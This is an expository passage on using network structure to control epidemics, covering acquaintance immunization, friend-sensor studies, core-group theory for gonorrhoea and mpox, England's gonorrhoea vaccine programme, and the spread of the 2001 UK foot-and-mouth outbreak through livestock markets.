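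Choosing nodes by degree can also be a mistake when a network consists of communities joined by a few bridges. *Multiple Node Immunisation for Preventing Epidemics on Networks by Exact Multiobjective Optimisation* (2020) gives the example of a barbell-shaped network, in which a bridge with only two links is a better choice than a node with many. Suppose each end of the barbell is a group of six nodes, all linked to one another, and a thirteenth node joins the groups. Removing this bridge lowers Λ1 from 5.07 to 5.00. Removing any other single node lowers it less, because the opposite group stays intact and linked to the bridge. However, removing the bridge raises the threshold by only about 1%, so an infection that could persist before can almost certainly still persist. The main benefit is that an infection in one group cannot reach the other.

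The number of immunized nodes also doesn't account for differences in cost. Vaccinating a person with 20 contacts costs no more than vaccinating a person with two, but a busy market costs far more to close than a small one, and a central server costs far more to disconnect than a peripheral one. Suppose the cost of closing a node is proportional to its degree. In the 100-node example at λ = 0.25, closing eight hubs then costs 160 units, and closing 65 random nodes costs about 250. Targeting hubs is still cheaper, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of eight to about 1.5.

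When some nodes cost more to protect than others, the cheapest plan may protect more nodes. *Containing epidemic outbreaks by message-passing techniques* (2013) tested this on the network of a 34-member karate club, assigning higher immunization costs to members with more links. The best plans immunized more people than plans built by adding one person at a time, but cost less.

The calculations also assume that hubs use all their links. If every infected node instead makes the same number of contacts, A, the threshold without immunization is 1/A, and an infection dies out when λA(1 − p) is below 1, where p is the share of link ends that belong to immune nodes. Under random immunization p equals g, and under targeted immunization on a Barabási–Albert network it equals √g. If λA is 1.5, stopping the infection requires immunizing 33% of nodes at random or 11% by targeting. This reduction is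 worthwhile but modest compared with those in the earlier table.

Finally, people may respond to the removal of a hub by forming new links. Holme and colleagues doubted that their results would apply well to social networks, because an organization under attack would probably reorganize to protect itself. If another node takes over a removed hub's 20 links, the network is as vulnerable as before. If the hub's former partners spread their new links evenly among themselves, much of the benefit remains. In the 100-node example, the mean-field threshold is 0.087 with the hubs active, 0.68 if the hubs are removed and the lost links are not replaced, and 0.5 if the remaining 90 nodes replace them and have two links each. This problem is worse for closures than for vaccines and patches, which leave a hub working and give its partners no reason to form new links.

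## How can hubs be found without a map of the network?

Choosing nodes by degree requires a map, and for most populations nobody has one. But links lead to hubs more often than random picks do, so one can find hubs by asking nodes about their neighbours. In 2003, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, turned this into a method called acquaintance immunization:

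1. Pick a node at random.
2. Ask it for one of its neighbours, chosen at random.
3. Immunize that neighbour, and leave the first node as it is.
4. Repeat until enough nodes are immune.

The method doesn't require knowing any node's degree, and unlike tracing the partners of infected people, it can be used before an outbreak starts.

### Why the method finds hubs

If links join nodes at random, a query is equivalent to following a random link, so its chance of reaching a node is proportional to that node's degree. In the 100-node example, where 90 nodes have 2 links each and 10 hubs have 20 each, a query reaches a hub 53% of the time.

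With an average of p queries per node, a neighbour with k′ links fails to name a particular node with probability e^(−p/k′). If ν is the average of this probability over the nodes at the ends of links, a node with k links goes unnamed with probability ν^k, which falls exponentially as k increases. After 57 queries in the example, ν is about 0.87, so a node with two links has a 75% chance of still being unprotected, compared with 6% for a hub. About 32 nodes are then immune, including about nine hubs. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, that is just enough to prevent a large outbreak of any infection on a large network with this mix of degrees. Random immunization would require immunizing about 90 nodes to achieve the same result.

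For power-law networks with γ between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues put the critical share of immunized nodes at about 25%, compared with nearly 100% under random immunization. They also calculated how many nodes one has to ask:

| γ | Share of nodes asked, one neighbour each | Share asked, more than one neighbour each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 81% | about 40% |
| 3 | 52% | about 30% |
| 3.5 | 28% | about 20% |

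The 25% figure applies to sparse networks, in which many nodes have a single link. On a network with γ = 2.5 and at least three links per node, the same formula gives a critical share of about half. That is still much better than random immunization, but well above the tiny shares that can be enough against a weak infection when immunization targets nodes by degree.

Acquaintance immunization also needs fewer doses if the infection is weak. For an SIR infection with λ = 0.25 in the 100-node example, the critical share is about 13%, compared with 52% for random immunization.

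One variant immunizes a node only after two queries have named it. This takes more queries but wastes fewer doses, because a node with few links is unlikely to be named twice. After 100 queries in the example, immunizing nodes the first time they are named protects 99% of the hubs and 38% of the other nodes, or 44 nodes in all. Waiting until the second time protects 96% of the hubs and 11% of the others, or about 20 nodes.

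Gallos and colleagues improve the choice differently, by choosing a neighbour that has more links than the node itself, or more than some set number. They found this nearly as efficient as targeting by degree, though it requires a rough estimate of how well connected each node's neighbours are. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that a random walk, which moves from each node to a random neighbour, works about as well as acquaintance immunization. It needs only one starting point, so it suits a population with no list of members to sample from.

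### Named friends as an early warning

If named friends are better connected, they should also catch an infection sooner. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks* (2010), Christakis and Fowler tested this at Harvard College during the influenza season of late 2009. They recruited 319 students at random from 6,650 undergraduates, and 425 others whom those students had named as friends. Then they compared the two groups' epidemic curves from September to December.

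The friends' curve ran 13.9 days ahead of the random group's when measured by medical diagnoses (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6), but only 3.2 days ahead when measured by the symptoms students reported in twice-weekly surveys (2.2 to 4.3). The longer lead is better known, but it is based on fewer cases. Only 8% of the students, about 60 people, were diagnosed, while 32% reported symptoms. Both estimates use the whole season's data. The lead in diagnoses would have become statistically significant on day 16 if calculated from only the diagnoses available at the time. That was 46 days before the estimated peak in diagnoses.

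Students who rated themselves as more popular were not diagnosed with influenza significantly earlier, whereas each additional time that others named a student moved the curve 5.7 days earlier. This supports a practical argument that Cohen and colleagues make for their method, which is that it relies on what people report about others instead of their estimates of their own contacts.

Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, repeated the comparison on Twitter, using six months of data on how hashtags spread among 40 million users. They drew five random samples of 50,000 users and matched each with a group of the same size made up of accounts those users followed. For the 32 most widespread hashtags, the followed accounts used them 7.1 days earlier on average than the random samples, and were earlier for 30 of the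 32.

Part of that lead comes from how often the followed accounts posted, not from their network position. They posted 154 messages each on average, compared with 55 in the random group, so they would tend to use any hashtag first. To allow for this, Garcia-Herranz and colleagues shuffled the times of the posts and measured the lead again. The real lead fell outside the range of the shuffled leads for about 65% of the 24 hashtags that first appeared during the study. The length of the warning also varied, from 20 days to none.

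Monitoring more people does not always help. A small sample contains too few cases to show a difference between the friends and the random group, but the two groups overlap more as the sample grows. On Twitter, moderate samples worked best.

Whether hubs are the best people to monitor depends on the disease, the network and the purpose. *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compared monitoring hubs, random people and friends of random people on three networks, one of them based on wireless hotspot use in Montreal. For diseases with a low R0, hubs gave the earliest and most accurate information about the start and peak of an outbreak. But they could mislead if R0 was high, if the network had strong communities, or if the aim was to follow the general course of the disease.

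### Field trials in villages

The largest field trials have used named friends to spread something useful rather than to stop something harmful. *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. The researchers gave multivitamins, or chlorine for purifying water, to 5% of the people in a village, along with tickets to pass on. Anyone who exchanged a ticket at a local shop received the product and four more tickets. Each product was introduced in nine villages through random villagers, in nine through friends named by random villagers, and in nine through the villagers named most often.

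| First recipients | Multivitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
| Named friends | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most-named villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Choosing named friends as recipients worked best for vitamins, but the choice of recipients made no significant difference for chlorine. The vitamin result is less certain than it might seem from the number of tickets, because each method was used in only nine villages. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, named friends still did better than random villagers in the first round of tickets, but there was no clear difference in the second.

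The most-named villagers were named 2.2 times as often as random villagers, and the named friends only 1.4 times as often. Yet the most-named recipients did no better than random ones with either product. Kim and colleagues suggest that popular people tend to be friends with each other and so reach the same part of the village, while named friends are more spread out.

Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, looked again at the villages where the most-named people had received the products. Fewer people took up chlorine in villages where links were more concentrated on a few people, but vitamin uptake showed no such pattern. With so few villages, other differences between them could explain this. Hsiao and Christakis argue that people make a habit of treating water only after several of their contacts have, and that a village built around a few hubs has too few links among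 everyone else to provide this reinforcement.

They illustrated the argument with a simulation of 100 people, each of whom adopts a behaviour once 15% of their contacts have. When the best-connected tenth adopted it first, everyone followed on an Erdős–Rényi network, but only slightly more than half did on a scale-free one. But a virus can spread through a single contact, so the failure of hubs to promote chlorine is no reason to doubt the value of vaccinating them.

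Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, ran a larger trial, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited selected households for 22 months to teach the care of mothers and young children. The researchers varied the share of households visited, from none to all, and whether they chose households at random or chose friends of random households. They then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice in every household.

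Choosing friends seems to have a real but small benefit. It was discernibly more efficient than choosing at random for 34 of the 117 measures, and it lowered the share of households that needed visits by 7.4 percentage points on average. For example, visiting 32% of households through friends made the belief that fathers should attend prenatal care about as common as visiting 39% at random did. Counting only households that received most of their visits, choosing friends was more efficient for 93 measures, but the average reduction was 2.9 points. The reduction was 1.5 points for changing households that nobody visited, where any effect must have come through other villagers.

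Asking a more direct question may identify better spreaders. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, asked people in Indian villages who would be good at spreading news. The villagers named people who were central to the flow of information, not simply people with many friends or a powerful position. Information spread more than 65% further when at least one of these people received it first than when it started with random or high-status villagers. This method relies on villagers' judgement of one another, so it might not identify the people who spread an infection.

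*Social network fragmentation and community health*, a 2017 study led by Goylette Chami, mapped friendships and health advice in 17 Ugandan villages and calculated which households to remove to break up the networks. Acquaintance immunization did better than choosing health workers, village leaders and schoolteachers. According to the University of Cambridge, removing an average of 32% of households was enough to reach the threshold for controlling disease. These results were calculated on real networks, and the study did not test whether the strategy reduced infections.

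Being well connected does not help with every task. *Diffusion of treatment in social networks and mass drug administration* (Chami, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2017), a companion study, followed the volunteers who deliver deworming drugs in the same district. The number of links a volunteer had did not predict how many households they visited, but volunteers visited more when more of their friends were friends with each other. Volunteers near the top on this second measure reached an estimated 78% of households, and those near the bottom 69%. The drugs did not pass from household to household, so a volunteer had to visit every one.

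None of these trials measured whether protecting named friends stops an infection. The Harvard study provides better evidence on that point because the friends caught influenza earlier, as one would expect if infection could reach them by more paths, but it did not measure how many others they infected.

### When asking for a neighbour works poorly

Acquaintance immunization has no advantage over random immunization if every node has the same number of links, since Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives both methods the same critical share. A little variation in degree is enough to help. On an Erdős–Rényi network with an average of four links per node, the formula gives a critical share of 60%, compared with 75% for random immunization. Degree also varied fairly little in the Honduran villages of the first trial, where a named friend was named about 1.4 times as often as a random villager.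 The trial's modest gains therefore don't show what the method could achieve on a network with large hubs.

The links that people report may also differ from those that carry the infection. Students catch influenza from roommates, classmates and strangers as well as from friends. Christakis and Fowler therefore treat being named as a sign that a person is central, not as evidence of who infected whom. If the reported links were unrelated to those that carry the infection, the method would be no better than random immunization.

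Some of the people named as contacts cannot be identified. In the Ugandan deworming study, researchers could not match about 5% of the names to residents. *Semi-supervised record linkage for construction of large-scale sociocentric networks in resource-limited settings*, another East African study, reports that in larger communities an algorithm matched an average of only 30% of named contacts in Kenya and 50% in Uganda. If the failures are random, the campaign only has to ask more people, but if many of the unmatched contacts live elsewhere, it will miss people who could bring the infection in.

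Links can also have a direction. *Dueling biological and social contagions* reports that among the Harvard students, the friends named each other in only 158 of 750 pairs. Influenza can pass either way between two friends, whoever named whom, but some infections travel in only one direction. A node's contribution to spread then depends on the number of its incoming links multiplied by the number of its outgoing links. Protecting a node that can catch the infection from 100 others but cannot pass it on does not protect anyone else.

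### Asking a machine for a neighbour

Finding a computer's neighbours means reading a record of its links, and the right record depends on how the infection spreads. Connection logs list the machines the computer has exchanged data with. An address book lists the people an e-mail worm could send itself to. A dependency list names the software packages a program needs, any of which could bring in malicious code. None of these records helps against a worm that contacts addresses at random.

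E-mail worms and malicious packages spread in opposite directions along the recorded links. A worm travels from the owner of an address book to the people in it, so picking random entries finds people who are likely to receive the worm, though not necessarily people with large address books. Malicious code travels from a package to every program that lists it, so picking random dependencies finds the packages from which an infection could reach the most programs. Suppose 1,000 programs each list ten packages, and 900 of them list the same one. Picking a random program and then a random package from its list finds that package 9% of the time, and 20 such picks find it at least once 85% of the time. Connection logs usually show which machine opened each connection, so one can follow the links in either direction. It is better to choose among distinct machines than among log entries, because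 a single busy connection can otherwise dominate the sample.

Machines can easily provide complete lists of their neighbours, which removes much of the reason to ask for only one. An organization that holds all the logs can count the links and protect the hubs directly. Acquaintance immunization is more useful when the records belong to many separate owners who will not share them, since each owner has to reveal only one contact. The answers may be wrong, for example if an infected machine has false records. Cohen and colleagues suggest adding some randomness as a partial safeguard against manipulation, by occasionally skipping a named node and occasionally immunizing a randomly chosen one directly.

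## Does treating the most sexually active groups control sexually transmitted infections?

Epidemiologists proposed targeting hubs long before physicists did. In the 1970s they concluded that gonorrhoea persisted in the United States because of a small, very sexually active part of the population, which they called the core group. In models, treating or immunizing the core group works far better than treating people at random. Results from real programmes are mostly consistent with this, though few studies have isolated the effect of targeting. Targeting cannot make up for an ineffective vaccine, which may be the problem with England's gonorrhoea vaccination programme.

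### Why gonorrhoea needs a core group

Gonorrhoea is close to an SIS infection, because people who recover from it gain little or no immunity. In 1972 the United States began to screen as many women as possible, on the view that gonorrhoea was everybody's problem. Hethcote and Yorke (1984) explain in *Gonorrhea Transmission Dynamics and Control* why that view did not fit the data. Using a model in which everyone is equally active, they estimated an R0 of 1.4 from the effects of the screening, which implies that prevalence should settle at 29%. But they put the actual number of cases at about 2 million a year among 20 million people at risk. Each case lasted about a month, so fewer than 1% of those people had gonorrhoea at any one time.

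Because so few partners were already infected, gonorrhoea could level off only if R0 were almost exactly 1. In that case, screening that cured about 10% of infected women should have eliminated the disease, but it did not. Computer viruses later posed the same puzzle.

Some part of the population must therefore have a much higher prevalence. If half of all infected people belonged to a core with a prevalence of 20%, the core would have about 417,000 members, or 2% of those at risk. Outside the core, almost every partner is healthy, yet the number of cases does not grow, so each case there must infect fewer than one other person on average. If the whole core became immune, gonorrhoea would die out everywhere. Yorke, Hethcote and Nold (1978), in *Dynamics and control of the transmission of gonorrhea*, had already concluded that saturation in the core limits the number of cases, and that the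 core keeps the disease endemic.

Hethcote and Yorke illustrate this with two groups. Core members have a new partner every 5 days, everyone else has one every 50 days, and there are 50 other people for each core member. An infection lasts 25 days and passes to every new partner who is healthy. A core member therefore infects up to 5 people, and anyone else infects up to 0.5. The average over the whole population is

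(1 × 5 + 50 × 0.5)/51 = 0.59

which suggests that the infection should die out. But a new partner is a core member one time in six, although only one person in 51 is, because core members take part in so many encounters. The average over newly infected people is

R0 = (1/6) × 5 + (5/6) × 0.5 = 1.25

so the infection persists. It settles at 28% of the core and 3.8% of everyone else. Core members then account for only 13% of the cases but cause 60% of them. (The example has about six times as many cases per person as the estimate for the United States, so it illustrates the mechanism and does not describe the country.)

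In this example, R0 falls below 1 once 30% of the core, or 0.6% of the population, is immune. Random immunization would have to reach 20% of the population to have the same effect.

### The variance formula

In the 1980s, Roy Anderson and Robert May gave a general form of this calculation that does not require dividing people into groups. They wrote R0 = βcD, where β is the chance of transmission per partnership, D is the average duration of infection, and c is the effective rate of acquiring new partners:

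c = m + σ²/m

Here m and σ² are the mean and variance of the rate. If we count partners per 25-day infection, the two-group example has a mean of 0.588 and a variance of 0.389, so c is 0.588 + 0.389/0.588 = 1.25, as before.

This is the same expression as ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the average degree at the end of a random link, with partners per unit of time in place of links. Epidemiologists therefore had the mathematics behind the network threshold well before 2001, when Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani added the case in which unlimited variance removes the threshold. Like the mean-field theory, Anderson and May's formula assumes random mixing and constantly changing partners, so it suits short partnerships better than long ones.

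### Partner surveys and the disputed power law

Whether the variance is unlimited depends on the distribution of partner numbers. Liljeros, Edling and colleagues (2001), in *The Web of Human Sexual Contacts*, analysed a 1996 survey of 2,810 Swedes aged 18 to 74. Beyond about five partners in the previous year, the share of people with at least k partners fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 2.5 for women and 2.3 for men. Liljeros and colleagues concluded that safer-sex campaigns should target people with many partners.

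Those exponents, which look low enough to remove the threshold, describe the share of people with k partners or more. The exponent γ, for the share with exactly k, is larger by one, or about 3.5 for women and 3.3 for men. James Holland Jones and Mark Handcock argued in 2003 that γ is above 3, so the variance is finite, and that measures which make transmission less likely could eradicate an infection. Liljeros and colleagues replied in *Distributions of number of sexual partnerships have power law decaying tails* that their own estimates had also put γ above 3. They added that any finite population has a finite variance, and that the variance here is so much larger than the mean that any threshold must be very low.

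Jones and Handcock were right that these data do not imply a zero threshold. The data also cannot determine the exponent, γ. In the reply, estimates of γ for men's partners in the previous year range from 2.7 to 4.1, depending on the curve and on which men the fit includes. For lifetime partners, γ is between 2.2 and 2.4 for men and just above 3 for women. People do not have all their lifetime partners during one infection, so the lifetime count is more relevant to HIV, which people carry for years, than to gonorrhoea.

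Later work makes a single power law less likely. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* reviews Norwegian data in which people with more past partners gained new ones faster, but the rate rose less than proportionally with the number of past partners, which limits the size of hubs. *Phylogenetic Networks and Parameters Inferred from HIV Nucleotide Sequences* reconstructed HIV transmission networks in Uganda. A power law fitted all the sequences together, but a different curve fitted each of the three groups studied: fishing communities, sex workers and the general population.

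The number of partners is also an imperfect measure of exposure. *Epidemic Spread on Weighted Networks* reports a correlation of only 0.15 between people's number of partners and their number of sex acts in a British survey. People with many partners must then tend to have fewer acts with each, which makes them less important for spreading infections that rarely pass in a single act. Surveys can also understate the importance of hubs. Men report more female partners than women report male ones, although the totals should match, and one reason may be that surveys reach too few sex workers and so miss some of the largest hubs.

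### Finding the core through its infections

A clinic usually cannot tell who belongs to the core, but people who have just had gonorrhoea are more likely than others to belong to it, and the people who infected them are even more likely to. Hethcote and Yorke used the two-group example to compare three ways of targeting these people, each with a less selective method. They assumed a vaccine would give immunity for six months on average.

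| Method | People reached | Reduction in cases | Yearly cases prevented per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening at random | Half the population each year | 14% | 0.17 |
| Rescreening treated patients | Half of patients | 25% | 0.67 |
| Tracing people the patients infected | 1 for every 100 cases | 5% | 5.3 |
| Tracing people who infected the patients | 1 for every 100 cases | 11% | 12.3 |
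| Vaccinating at random | 5% of the population each year | 12% | 1.5 |
| Vaccinating treated patients | One-fifth of patients | 59% | 7.3 |

The last column is comparable only within each pair of rows, because screening counts everyone tested, while tracing counts only infected people found and cured. Tracing the people who infected patients works better than tracing the people patients infect, because 60% of the first group are core members, compared with 13% of the second. *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population Divided into Eight Groups*, which divides people by sex, activity and symptoms, found a threefold advantage for tracing infectors.

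The United States changed its strategy in 1975 to include retesting patients four to six weeks after treatment. In clinics, 5% to 20% of these tests were positive. Indiana found that almost all of its positive results came from patients who had caught gonorrhoea again within weeks, not from failed treatments, and it moved resources to rescreening in 1976. In another study that Hethcote and Yorke quote, 492 of 7,347 clinic patients (7%) had repeated infections and accounted for 29% of the clinic's cases. These figures confirm that infections are concentrated in a few people, but they do not measure how much gonorrhoea declined as a result of reaching them.

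*Temporal and social aspects of gonorrhea transmission* used contact tracing in Colorado Springs to examine transmission more directly. For each group of patients, it added up the days between each contact's last sexual exposure and treatment. One group, Black heterosexual men in the military who lived in the areas with the most gonorrhoea, generated 27% of the total. The measure rises with the number of contacts and the time they wait for treatment, so faster treatment would lower it even if nobody had fewer partners.

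Partner tracing, which clinics now call partner notification, remains a standard tool. It has become more urgent as gonorrhoea grows resistant to ceftriaxone, the main antibiotic for it. England recorded 13 resistant cases in 2024, 29 in 2025 and 17 by early May 2026, according to the *Sexually transmitted infections quarterly report, England, June 2026* (2026). With so few cases, tracing can still break individual chains of infection. In *Increase in cases of ceftriaxone resistant gonorrhoea acquired in England* (2026), the UK Health Security Agency asked clinics to make every effort to notify, test and treat partners.

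Antibiotic resistance is another drawback of treating the core heavily. Antibiotics cure infections with susceptible strains and leave resistant strains with less competition. If clinics use the drugs most in the group that transmits most, a resistant strain gains this advantage where it can spread fastest. Vaccines and condoms do not give resistant strains this advantage.

### Programmes with sex workers

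Thailand ran the best-known condom programme of this kind. From 1989 the government supplied condoms to brothels, required their use, and penalised establishments rather than workers for breaches. Robert Hanenberg and colleagues reported in 1994 that condom use in commercial sex had risen from 14% to 94% by 1993, according to sex workers, while recorded cases of the five main sexually transmitted diseases among men had fallen by 79%. Men also visited sex workers less often, partly from fear of AIDS, so condoms do not account for the whole decline. Still, a programme in brothels coincided with a large fall in disease among men across the country, as core group theory predicts.

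India's Avahan programme worked with sex workers, their clients and other high-risk groups in six states. A 2011 evaluation by Marie Ng and colleagues estimated that it had prevented about 100,000 HIV infections in the general population by 2008. The estimate comes from comparing districts where the programme was more intensive with districts where it was less intensive, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

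### Mpox and immunity among the most active

Mpox, a viral infection that spreads through close contact, does leave immunity. Before 2022 it mostly passed from animals to people in central and western Africa. *Modeling the 2022 mpox outbreak with a mechanistic network model* reports that health authorities identified more than 87,000 cases worldwide within a year of the 2022 outbreak, mostly among gay, bisexual and other men who have sex with men. Akira Endo and colleagues argued in 2022 that the small share of these men who have very many partners could sustain an outbreak that would die out in other networks.

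The same argument may explain why the outbreak stopped growing so soon. The most active men catch the infection first, and once immune they no longer pass it on. If the infection in the two-group example left lasting immunity, the outbreak would stop growing after about 4% of the population had caught it, including 28% of the core. If everyone were equally active and R0 were the same, it would stop growing only after 20% had caught it.

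Real partner numbers are more uneven than that. In *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* (2023), Murayama, Pearson, Endo and colleagues calculated that an mpox outbreak could stop growing after infecting fewer than 1% of sexually active men who have sex with men. In many countries and US states, the outbreak peaked when recorded cases equaled 0.1% to 0.5% of these men. *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City* (2025) likewise found that a heavy-tailed sexual network can explain the trend there. Early introductions of the virus produced larger clusters than later ones, and the largest clusters probably began before the city had identified a dozen cases.

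This fits the data well, but vaccination and changes in behaviour would also have slowed the outbreak, and their effects are hard to separate from immunity after infection. Vaccination probably mattered more in the years that followed. England had 3,553 cases in 2022 and between 137 and 268 in each of the next three years, although travellers kept bringing the virus in. *Sexually transmitted infections and screening for chlamydia in England* (2026) attributes the low numbers to vaccine immunity among those most at risk. The strategy may work poorly against another strain, clade Ib, which *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus* (Miura, Leung and colleagues, 2026) treats as spreading through both sexual and nonsexual contact.

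### England's gonorrhoea vaccine

In August 2025, England began the first national vaccination programme against gonorrhoea, using 4CMenB, a vaccine developed against a related bacterium that causes meningitis. The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) announced that the vaccine would go to people at highest risk, including gay and bisexual men with several recent partners and a bacterial sexually transmitted infection in the past year. The department hoped to avert up to 100,000 cases. By the end of December, clinics had reported 36,090 first doses, though some had not yet reported.

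Gonorrhoea diagnoses in England fell from 85,370 in 2023 (reported by Pulse Today) to 71,766 in 2024 and 63,943 in 2025. In 2025 they fell by 6% among gay and bisexual men, the main group offered the vaccine, and by 17% among everyone else. In the last quarter of the year, however, the fall was larger among gay and bisexual men, at 12% compared with 6% among others. This is too little evidence to credit the vaccine, because diagnoses among these men had been falling since 2023.

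The GoGoVax trial randomly assigned about 600 gay and bisexual men in Australia who had recently had gonorrhoea or syphilis to receive either the 4CMenB vaccine or a placebo. *Randomized Trial Finds 4CMenB Does Not Reduce Gonorrhea in MSM*, from Consultant360, reports an estimated efficacy against gonorrhoea of −0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −26.2% to 19.9%. Two other randomized trials also found no protection, according to the Kirby Institute's *Meningococcal B vaccine ineffective in gonorrhoea prevention*.

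England based its programme on observational studies that suggested 30% to 40% protection. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to an RCT of the meningococcal B vaccine*, UKHSA replied that the Australian men may have had a different level of risk from those vaccinated in England, and that its advisers had reviewed the trial in June 2026 without recommending a change. The reply is not very convincing, because a recent bacterial infection is one of England's criteria for vaccination. The vaccine might work better in people who have never had gonorrhoea, but a programme aimed at the core will mostly reach people who have.

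In the two-group example, 30% of the core must be immune. A vaccine with 35% efficacy could achieve that if 86% of the core received it. A vaccine with 20% efficacy, the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval, would fall short even if every core member were vaccinated. Failure of the English programme would therefore be poor evidence against targeting.

### Who is in the core, and whom they meet

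Core group theory can be circular. Hethcote and Yorke define the core as the groups with a prevalence of at least 20%, so the core has high prevalence by definition. Liljeros and colleagues called the concept somewhat arbitrary, because the number of partners varies smoothly, with no boundary between the core and everyone else. Hethcote and Yorke accept that there is no sharp division and use two groups for convenience. The variance formula avoids the problem because it uses only the numbers of partners. The theory also predicted that recently cured patients would often be infected again, which could have turned out to be false.

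People also enter and leave the core. If members stayed for two years on average and their replacements were unvaccinated, protection from a single campaign that immunized the entire core would fall below the required 30% in about two and a half years. A programme therefore has to keep finding new members, or protect people before anyone knows who will join the core. England takes the second approach by vaccinating schoolchildren against human papillomavirus, which causes genital warts. Between 2019 and 2025, the rate of first diagnoses of genital warts among women aged 15 to 24 fell by 89%. When a vaccine is that effective and long-lasting, protecting everybody can be simpler than looking for hubs.

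The core group's choice of partners matters as much as how active the group is. The two-group example assumes that people mix in proportion to their activity. The table varies who partners with whom while keeping each person's number of partners the same.

| Partners of core members | R0 |
|---|---|
| Only other core members | 5 |
| Anyone, in proportion to activity | 1.25 |
| Only people outside the core | 0.93 |

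In the first case, 80% of the core has to be immune to stop the infection, while in the last case the infection dies out without any programme. Commercial sex may be closer to the last case. *Exploring sexual contact networks by analyzing a nationwide commercial-sex review website* used customer reviews from Japan and found that the most popular sex workers mostly saw infrequent clients, while frequent clients tended to see less popular workers.

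Mixing also explains why a person's number of partners can be a poor guide to their risk. Of the women with gonorrhoea at English clinics in 2025 who reported any partner in the past three months, 60% reported only one. These women's risk came from their partner's other contacts. Partner notification can reach that partner, but selecting women by their number of partners would not.

The most serious practical objection is that labelling a group as a source of disease can drive its members away from clinics. The published Colorado Springs result identifies the group by race and occupation, and a campaign based on that description could easily do harm. Sex workers and men who have sex with men already faced social and legal barriers to care when Hethcote and Yorke listed them as likely core members. If fear of exposure delays treatment, targeting can raise the reproduction number it is meant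 to lower. In the two-group example, R0 rises from 1.25 to 2.1 if core members stay infected for twice as long. Rescreening and partner notification don't require such a label, since they select people by a recent infection or a recent partner, but both depend on patients trusting a clinic enough to return and to name their sexual partners.

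## How did livestock markets spread foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2001?

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. It causes blisters and lameness but rarely kills adult animals. In February 2001, infected sheep passed through markets in northern England before anyone knew the virus was in the country. The markets were hubs, and they were easy to identify, unlike the members of a core group. But by the time the government closed them, the virus had reached most of the areas where it would later do damage.

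### From one pig farm to the whole country

The UK government report *Origin of the UK Foot and Mouth Disease epidemic in 2001* (Defra, 2002) traces the epidemic to Burnside Farm in Northumberland. Pigs there ate waste food and probably caught the virus from infected meat in late January or early February. The wind then carried the virus to sheep at Prestwick Hall Farm, about five kilometres away.

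On 13 February, Hexham market sold 16 sheep from Prestwick Hall in a group of 19. One dealer bought ten of the group and two days later took them, with 174 other sheep, to the larger market at Longtown in Cumbria. At least 24,500 sheep passed through Longtown between 14 and 23 February and went to 181 buyers. Another dealer brought infected sheep from Longtown to Devon, which eventually had 173 infected premises. According to Defra, that dealer's purchase was the only reason the disease reached the county.

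Vets first suspected the disease on 19 February, in pigs at an abattoir in Essex that had received animals from Burnside. National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) gives the number of premises that the virus had reached by then and later:

| Date | Premises infected so far |
|---|---|
| Before the first suspicion on 19 February | at least 48 |
| Confirmation on 20 February | at least 57 |
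| National movement ban on 23 February | about 119 |
| Last case on 30 September | 2,026 |

The government slaughtered 4.2 million animals to control the disease. Another 2.3 million died under welfare schemes, mostly because farmers could not move or sell them. These totals leave out many newborn lambs and calves.

Sources disagree about how many premises caught the virus directly from Longtown. Defra puts the number at 71 or more by 23 February. Green, Kiss and Kao (2006), in *Modelling the initial spread of foot-and-mouth disease through animal movements*, used later official lists and counted only six of the 78 premises infected by that date. They also counted one suspected case and 61 premises that the authorities culled as "dangerous contacts" of Longtown. The total is 68, so Defra may have included premises that received exposed sheep but never had a confirmed case. In both accounts,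 livestock movements carried the virus across the country, but Longtown's direct share of the early cases could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than half.

The government waited three days after confirming the disease before banning livestock movements. The official *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report* quotes an estimate by the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse that an immediate ban would have cut the epidemic to between a third and a half of its actual size. A rough check supports the upper end of that range. On 20 February the virus had reached 57 of the 119 premises, or 48%. If those 57 had led to as many later cases per premises as the 119 did, the epidemic would have been about half as large.

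### A network with one-way links

In a livestock network, the nodes are farms, markets, dealers' premises and abattoirs, and the links are movements of animals. Each link has a direction, because a batch of sheep can carry the virus to its buyer but not back to its seller. Each link also has a date. If a farm sells sheep on Monday and buys infected ones on Tuesday, Monday's sale can't have spread that infection, but a map without dates would show a path from the seller of the infected sheep to Monday's buyer.

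The direction of the links changes the threshold. Let k_in be the number of batches that a premises receives during one infectious period, and k_out the number it sends. Every movement has one sender and one receiver, so k_in and k_out have the same average, ⟨k⟩. A random movement leads to a premises with a probability proportional to k_in. The premises it reaches therefore sends out, on average,

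⟨k_in·k_out⟩/⟨k⟩

batches. If each batch transmits the infection with probability T, then R0 is T⟨k_in·k_out⟩/⟨k⟩, and the threshold is

Tc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in·k_out⟩

Unlike Newman's formula for two-way links, this calculation does not need to subtract the link by which the infection arrived, because nothing can leave by that link.

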